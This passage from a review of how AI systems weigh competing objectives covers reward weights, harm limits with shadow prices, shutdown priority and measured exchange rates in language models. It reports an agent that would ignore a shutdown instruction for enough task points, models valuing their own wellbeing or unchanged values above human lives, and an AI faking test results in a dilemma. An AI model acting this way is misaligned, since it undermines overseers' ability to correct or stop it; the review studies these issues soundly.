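On the data that people annotated, the measurements were a fairly good guide to whether objectives conflict. Correctness and helpfulness improved together, so a dial between them would offer users a false choice. On the GPT-4 data, the measurements suggested agreement, but the second objective got worse at every weight. The models in that case wrote up to about 970 words, much of it repetitive. Discouraging repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent conflict may have had nothing to do with honesty or truthfulness. However, a single reward model scored both versions, so Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the responses improved or the reward model penalises repetition.

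This method gives helpfulness a weight of w and the other objective a weight of 1 − w, so one point of helpfulness offsets w/(1 − w) points of the other. Equal changes in w therefore change this exchange rate by unequal amounts. Moving w from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the rate from 0.67 to 1, but moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the rate from 4 to 9.

Training a model for every weight takes a lot of compute, so for helpfulness and harmlessness Tsoi and Dönmez tried using the existing model with the nearest weight, or merging the parameters of the two nearest. The nearest model differed from one trained at the target weight by an average of 1.06 points on helpfulness and 2.32 on harmlessness, while merged models differed by 1.11 and 1.18. Merging did badly on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. This may be because equal changes in weight don't produce equal changes in the exchange rate, and the merge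 combined a model with an exchange rate of 4 and one that ignored harmlessness entirely. The researchers used small language models and trained each only once, so the exact gaps are less informative than the general warning that a weight is "not a promise" about behaviour.

### Harm limits and the prices they imply

Developers may find it easier to say how much harm they would tolerate than to put a price on it. They can train one model to score usefulness and another to score harm, then look for the most useful behaviour that keeps average harm below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that, if some behaviour can meet the limit with room to spare, this amounts to choosing a multiplier λ and scoring each response as

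usefulness − λ × harm

They call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". It is an exchange rate, the number of points of usefulness that offset one unit of harm, and its value depends on the limit.

Suppose a language model has two ways to answer a prompt and at first uses them equally often. The bold answer is 2 points more useful and causes one unit of harm, and the cautious answer causes none. With the drift penalty β at 1, ideal training makes the probability of the bold answer

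P = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − λ))

Only the bold answer causes harm, so P is also the average harm. Setting it equal to the limit gives λ:

| Limit on average harm | λ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 |

Without a limit, the model would give the bold answer 88% of the time, so a limit of 90% changes nothing and its Lagrange multiplier is zero. Tightening the limit from 50% to 10% roughly doubles the multiplier, although the harm is no worse.

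The exchange rate can also change while the limit on harm stays fixed. If bold answers were 3 points more useful instead of 2, λ would have to be 5.2 to keep average harm at 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues warn that a multiplier calibrated on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts that users send. Similarly, a health service's fixed budget implies a price per QALY that changes as new treatments arrive.

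A limit on average harm still allows harm to be traded for usefulness. With λ at 4.2, a response that causes one unit of harm scores higher than a harmless one if it is 5 points more useful. Developers who want no response to exceed a certain level of harm have to apply the limit to each response.

Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from a small set of prompts, then sample several responses to each new prompt and pick the one with the best combined score. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining the language model, and performed nearly as well as methods that do retrain it. The theory applies to choices between whole responses and is only a rule of thumb for methods that steer a response word by word.

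Other systems adjust the multiplier during training. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while average harm exceeded the limit and fell once harm dropped below it. Looser limits made the models more helpful but less harmless. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well, so the limit reflects their own judgment of the trade-off. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) makes the connection between weights and limits explicit by including hand-set weights for some objectives and multipliers for others in the same formula.

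*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed penalty only when average harm is above the limit. Developers know the penalty in advance, but it drops to zero below the limit, so training does not reward reducing harm any further.

### Strict priority and thresholds

With any finite multiplier on harm, enough usefulness can still outweigh it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that this is unacceptable when a person tells an AI agent to shut down. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for obeying and 1 for each task it finishes. It scores higher by ignoring the instruction if doing so lets it finish at least 11 more tasks. A larger finite bonus for obeying only raises that number, and an infinite bonus gives every obedient option the same infinite score, so the score no longer separates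 good work from bad.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving obedience strict priority, so that the task only breaks ties. The two utilities then have no common scale (they are "non-Archimedean"), because no number of finished tasks is worth as much as one act of obedience. They suggest building this priority in and learning only the task's utility from data. If the data didn't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent would learn to favour whichever outcome people chose more often.

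Strict priority works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an agent that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch a coffee by car, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. It would refuse to drive for any other benefit, however large, unless that benefit included saving lives. Few people want that, and Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment showed that even people who call a value absolute often accept very small risks to it.

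Another difficulty with strict priority is that a lower-ranked goal counts only when options tie on the higher one. Ties are common when the higher goal is obeying a shutdown instruction, because an option either obeys it or doesn't. But a learned harmlessness score might be 3.1416 for one response and 3.1417 for another, and the second would rank higher even if it were useless. Strict priority therefore suits clear rules better than scored qualities. Shutdown also has the advantage that engineers can prepare for it, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

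Developers could soften strict priority with a threshold, for instance by ignoring any risk of death below one in a million. The agent could then drive, but the ignored risks add up. After 10,000 actions that each carry a 0.9-in-a-million risk, the chance that the agent has killed someone is about 0.9%.

Treating similar scores as ties causes a different problem. Suppose harmlessness comes first, but gaps of less than 1 point count as ties:

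| Response | Harmlessness | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |

If an agent prefers response A to B and B to C for usefulness, but C to A for harmlessness, its preferences form a cycle. Its choice can then depend on the order in which it compares the responses.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Strict priority still ranks every pair of options. Wang discusses options that have no ranking, like those of Sartre's student, and argues that agents built as optimisers can't identify such options, because one weighted sum is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

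Some systems avoid summing objectives by listing the undominated options, those that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. Wang shows that two options can both be on this list whether one is clearly preferred, they are equally good, or they are incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both undominated if a person can do only one, since each offers something the other lacks, but the choice is easy. Two baskets of apples and oranges that a shopper likes equally can both be undominated, and so can two baskets the shopper can't rank. An even split in an agent's own probabilities isn't a reliable sign of incommensurability either, because ignorance or indifference could also produce it.

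The agent also has to choose from the list eventually. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this choice requires hidden weights, an arbitrary pick or a person's judgment, and that asking a person every time doesn't scale.

Wang sees three harms in this. Experts who agree completely about values may still accept a range of weights, so an agent with one exact set misrepresents them. People may distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard. Choices can also be misleading training data, because someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deciding. The point about trust seems the weakest because, as Wang acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary software with the same limitation.

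As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, in which an agent has several reward models with slightly different weights and prefers an option only if all of them favour it. If they disagree, the choice is hard, and a small improvement to one option usually won't settle it. This would implement the economists' sets of utility functions, though Wang hasn't tested the concept.

The ensemble's designers would have to decide how far the models' weights may differ. The agent would treat nearly every choice as hard if the range were too wide, and almost none if it were too narrow. Two options that differ on two objectives can tie under at most one ratio of weights, so models with different ratios would never all score them equally. The ensemble can distinguish hard choices from ties only because its designers have decided which weights are acceptable.

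Reward models can also disagree because they need more data. Zhao and colleagues trained three reward networks for their traffic lights and asked the annotator about the scenes on which the networks disagreed most. That makes sense if more labels will resolve the disagreement, but in Wang's ensemble it should remain however many labels the agent gets. An agent can't distinguish these two cases from the disagreement alone.

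### An "incomparable" label

Developers could let annotators say that they can't rank two responses, instead of forcing them to choose. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing a choice makes rational people look careless. In their model, a person has two utilities, say for usefulness and kindness, and weights them slightly differently each time. If response A is better on both, the person always picks it. If A is 3 points more useful and 3 points less kind, and the weights vary around one half, the person picks A about half the time. A standard reward model fits the varying answers as noise, although neither utility has changed.

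Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which an AI assistant can act, do nothing or defer to a person. An assistant that is certain what the person wants and expects the person to make mistakes never defers, because deferring can only make the outcome worse. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, whereas assistants that tracked their own uncertainty sometimes did. When people can report that options are incomparable, the assistant no longer has to treat those cases as mistakes. In a simple simulated example, 100 choices of this kind were enough to recover how two hidden utilities ranked the options.

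Wang doubts that annotators could use such a label reliably. They would need to know that they are neither indifferent nor merely unsure, which Wang thinks takes more conceptual training than most people have. A small group of trained experts might manage it but wouldn't represent the public. Current methods don't make this distinction. Mu and colleagues use the same label for equally good responses and ambiguous judgments. The researchers in the traffic study used one label for "not sure" and "no difference", and discarded the 44% of comparisons that received it. Benavoli and colleagues add that a person may fail to choose because the difference is too small to notice, which differs from having two conflicting utilities.

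Follow-up questions may work better than a more precise label. Developers could use the small-improvement test, slightly improving one of the two responses and asking again, to separate indifference from an inability to rank. If the annotator was unsure of the facts, checking them should help. People may overlook a small improvement, and the extra questions take time, but the method needs no special training, which answers much of Wang's objection.

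### What to do once a choice is hard

An agent that identifies a hard choice still has no preference between the options. Sartre's student can resolve his choice by deliberating until he cares more about the war or about his mother. Wang argues that no current AI system can revise its own objectives in this way. A system could instead ask a person or pick at random, or its designers could try to give it the ability to change its goals.

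Asking the person works well when there is time. A chatbot can describe both options and let the user decide. The simulated traffic lights make a decision every five seconds, or 720 an hour, so asking about one in ten would mean 72 questions an hour from a single junction. Benavoli and colleagues find that when questions are penalised, an assistant that is certain of the person's utility never asks, and they advise people who want to stay in control not to penalise questions. But people have limited attention, and they may also find the choice hard, in which case asking gives them the responsibility without producing a preference.

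Picking at random is quick and may be fair. Wang accepts it for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for one like the student's, and notes that random picks make it harder to hold an agent accountable, because nothing in the agent determines the choice. A series of random picks can also leave an agent worse off than necessary, as happened to Broome's student, unless the agent keeps its picks consistent with at least one of its reward models.

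An agent that could rewrite its own priorities would come closest to what people do, but its goals might drift from theirs and its decisions would be harder to explain. Wang leaves open whether the benefits would justify those risks. The case for such an agent looks weak at present, because when a choice is too serious to settle by coin toss, there is usually time to ask someone. Road emergencies are an exception, but human drivers don't deliberate in those either.

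## Exchange rates measured in language models

Researchers can infer a trained language model's exchange rates, which its developers can't look up, by questioning it much as economists question people. They can also repeat each question thousands of times.

### How many lives equal one

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Each prompt described two states of the world, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The model had to choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a random utility model to the answers, with normally distributed noise that can vary in size between outcomes.

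To get exchange rates, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in one country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Setting two such curves equal shows how many lives in one country match a given number in another. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), where b₁ and b₂ are the values of b for the first and second countries. With a slope of 1 and a difference in b of 2.3, one life in the first country is worth about ten in the second.

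That is roughly the exchange rate between Japanese and American lives that Mazeika and colleagues report for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above American lives. It traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

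These ratios are hard to interpret without the slopes. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 gives the same ten-to-one rate. Suppose the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. With a gap of 2.3, the model picks a life in the favoured country over one in the other 99% of the time, but with a gap of 0.23 it does so 59% of the time. In the second case, it would also choose ten lives over one in the same country only 59% of the time. A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from strong favouritism, or from slight favouritism in a model that barely responds to numbers, like the Atlanta shoppers who valued 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds about equally. The researchers left out goods that the curve fitted badly, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a shallow curve can also fit well.

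The researchers argue that such preferences amount to a value system because they are coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or put software-engineering logs before them. But none of these changes gave the model a different task while it made the choice.

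### One model, five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's choices depend on its task. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering. One experiment compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved and the model's own shutdown. Another compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

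The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. Between any two tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the exchange rates moved more. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in every context, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest:

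| Model | Shift for the median pair | Shift at the 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69× | 29× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15× | 10× |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33× | 46× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49× | 156× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68× | 76× |

The median shift averages a factor of 2.47 across the models. For rates between human life and money, it is 1.89, so changing the writing task could nearly double the price of a life.

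The huge shifts in the last column are less informative. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero, so some ratios divide by a number close to zero. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates also exaggerates ordinary differences. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of about 1.55, and some of that must be sampling error. Still, context seems to matter more than chance or wording. In the country comparisons, changing the task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how random the model's answers were.

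These results undermine the claim that a model has one set of exchange rates, but they don't show that its choices are arbitrary. The two studies calculate rates differently, but as a rough guide, a ten-to-one rate that varied by a factor of 2.47 would range from about 6 to 16 without changing direction, while a rate of 1.5 to 1 could reverse. Some rankings did reverse between contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

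The question with no task attached, which earlier studies relied on, produced rankings that differed more from the rest than those from any other setting except the Reddit post. In the country comparisons, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average when given no task, and poorer countries more than they did on average in the video script. A developer who wants to know what rate a medical chatbot applies should therefore measure it in medical conversations.

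Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects. A model that helps with a Reddit post may just be imitating how a Reddit user would argue. People's answers also depend on the wording of survey questions, but researchers don't usually ask one person to write in five different voices.

### What models charge for a wait or a view

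Everyday goods allow a more direct comparison with people, because economists have already priced many of them. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models to decide for a user who had been offered money to put up with an inconvenience. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined the price as the amount the model accepted half the time.

The price for making a user wait an hour ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, the price was about €1 for Llama 3.3 70B and almost €150 for GPT-4o. Mixtral refused every offer up to €1,000 to cause even mild pain, but accepted less than 10 cents to make a hungry user wait an hour for food.

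Small changes to the prompt changed these prices a lot. GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user wrote in the first person. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese the model rejected every offer up to €1,000. Most models also sometimes rejected free money, such as a payment for waiting zero minutes, and some rejected round sums like €10 and €100. A single threshold hides these irregularities. Asking the models to reason first removed many of the irregularities but also changed the prices. Mixtral's, for example, fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

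Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 240 pairs of hotel rooms and compared the results with a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. These are the amounts in Hong Kong dollars that each would pay per night:

| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
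| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Minibar with alcohol | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Free smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and the club and free cancellation more. Gemini's valuations were closest to the guests' on most features. Llama's price of HK$1,874 for the club should not be taken literally, because room prices differed by at most HK$1,600, so its choices never tested whether it would pay that much.

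The club's description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and removing those details roughly halved its price for all three models. Adding a sentence about boats and sunsets doubled the price of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Hotels could exploit this by writing longer descriptions for travel assistants to read.

Telling the model about the user had even larger effects. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so no rate could be estimated. When the user was a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's price for the club rose to HK$92,562 a night. The formula divides by the weight on price, which is close to zero when someone else pays. The figure therefore mostly reflects how little price affected Gemini's choices, which is arguably appropriate given the prompt. After three examples of the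 traveller choosing the more expensive room, a higher price in itself made Gemini more likely to choose a room, and the method no longer worked.

GPT-4o did better on a more familiar trade-off. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) estimates that the model would pay $7.92 to save an hour of travel, which is within the inflation-adjusted range of $6.02–10.56 from an older survey of people. That range is low compared with other travel studies, though, and GPT-4o's values were closer to those of richer people than poorer ones.

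Models and people often choose differently on less familiar trade-offs. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six models, all now old, with people on 30 tasks. In 21 of the tasks, every model's choices differed significantly from people's.

### Stated priorities and actual choices

We can also ask a model directly which values matter most to it and check the answer against its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIRiskDilemmas, 3,000 scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, reporting that another AI has faked test results would halt promising trials for dying patients. A language model labelled each action with the values that support it. The researchers then ranked 16 values by how often the tested model chose the actions they supported,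 using a rating system like the one for chess players.

They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions such as which of two values is more important to uphold. The models' stated rankings did not match the rankings revealed by their choices, with rank correlations of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their choices. The revealed rankings were also more consistent across settings than the stated ones were across wordings.

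This is good evidence that a model's stated values don't predict its choices, but it doesn't show that the revealed ranking is the true one. Like the question about rent and commuting time, "Is privacy more important than care?" leaves out the amounts. If the scenarios paired serious privacy violations with small kindnesses, any sensible model would often choose privacy. The choices are also hypothetical, since the models only said what they would do.

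In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) made a tighter comparison by expressing both kinds of answer in the same units. They gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 15 survey-style tasks, such as dividing money with someone else or giving up money for the environment. The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In one, each token a player contributes earns the pair more than one token in total but returns less than one to the contributor.

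A model that contributes little may be selfish, or it may have failed to think ahead. The researchers therefore estimated preferences and decision errors together. The preferences consist of weights on money, inequality and the environment, and the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The decision errors include short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and choosing at random. The researchers fixed the overall scale of the preference weights by convention, as in other choice models.

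In the survey tasks, all three models valued a token for their partner about as much as a token for themselves. In the games, the partner's share of the weight on money was close to zero. At a share of 5%, for example, a model would give up one of its own tokens only if the partner gained at least 19. The models also put much less weight on the environment in the games. Predictions based on the survey tasks underestimated how much the models earned for themselves, while estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

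Allowing for errors makes it less likely that bad planning alone explains the gap. Abels and colleagues also compared predictions with choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, and the gap remained. But a game may suggest that the aim is to win, much as a Reddit post suggests a certain kind of opinion. In that case the exchange rates measured in games are specific to that context, though they would still matter to anyone who lets such models bargain or manage shared resources.

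A model may also not work harder for outcomes with higher fitted utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when the stakes are outcomes they prefer, such as saving lives in one country rather than another. The preferred outcomes had much higher fitted utility than the others, but the main result was null across 8,400 blind comparisons of quality. A model could have real preferences and still work equally hard for every cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that ranks lives unequally will act on that ranking elsewhere.

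### When moral value leaks into prices

Some models have trouble separating economic value from moral value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences that each mention a moral or immoral act and an unrelated object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch worn by a nurse who is present when someone donates a kidney. They asked models to rate economic value and compared the ratings with the object's retail price and the morality of the act.

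When Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects alone, its ratings correlated with price at 0.78. When the objects appeared in the sentences, that correlation fell to 0.24, and the ratings correlated with morality at 0.73. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, and almost absent in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0. Some models also gave lower grammar ratings to correct sentences about wicked acts. The researchers could repair the confusion by suppressing the pattern of internal activity that represents morality.

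People rated the grammar of the sentences almost independently of their morality, so they clearly don't share the models' confusion about grammar. The researchers used retail prices instead of human ratings for economic value, and people might also be unsure whether to price the watch or the kidney donation.

The finding matters if developers use a small model to score objectives separately and then add the scores, although this is an inference from the arithmetic. If the "economic" score rises by 0.4 points for every point of moral value, weights of 1 and 1 give moral value an effective weight of 1.4, so training starts with a different exchange rate from the one the developers intended.

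### Models that would not choose

Most of these studies force the model to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" as well. When asked about their values, the models chose one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Exchange rates from forced choices may therefore describe preferences that the models would not otherwise express.

Mazeika and colleagues found that on close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpreted this as a sign of indifference and counted such pairs as 50–50, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

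Averaging over both orders of the options is a sensible correction for order, but a 50–50 split could also mean that the model can't rank the options, or would decline if it could. If a model always answers "A" when the options are keeping a friend and receiving $1 million, the fitted exchange rate will equate keeping the friend with $1 million. The small-improvement test could show whether the model is indifferent, since an indifferent model should take $1.1 million in both orders.

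Newer models may refuse to choose. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the paper left it out of the analysis. It always refused some choices that concerned itself, and it refused least often when deciding for another AI agent. In a task about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome came first. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 never refused.

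The refusals depend so heavily on order that they are hard to read as principled objections. They came from a safety filter that gives no reason, so they may reveal little about the model's own preferences. But leaving the model out has the same drawback as deleting protesters from a survey.

### Whether the rates come from human text

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest this is because developers train them on much of the same text. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the effects of context also come from pretraining, since these effects appear in models from three countries. Neither study varied the training data, so both explanations remain guesses.

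Even if the rates come from training text, they needn't match the rates at which people make trade-offs. People write far more about some deaths than others, and few write down what they would give up to prevent one. GPT-4o's realistic value of travel time could come from text that reflects how travellers behave, or from text about transport economics.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers some evidence that models copy human preferences less often when doing so lowers the expected payoff. ChatGPT and Qwen chose between a safe option and a risky one, and the safe option was sometimes in a currency that people tend to prefer. The models picked the safe option in that currency 37.5% of the time when doing so didn't lower the expected payoff, but only 17% of the time when it halved the expected payoff.

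Later training can change the rates too. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to answer as a citizens' assembly would, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Another Llama model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, so the experiment shows that developers can replace a model's rates but not that the new rates match the public's.
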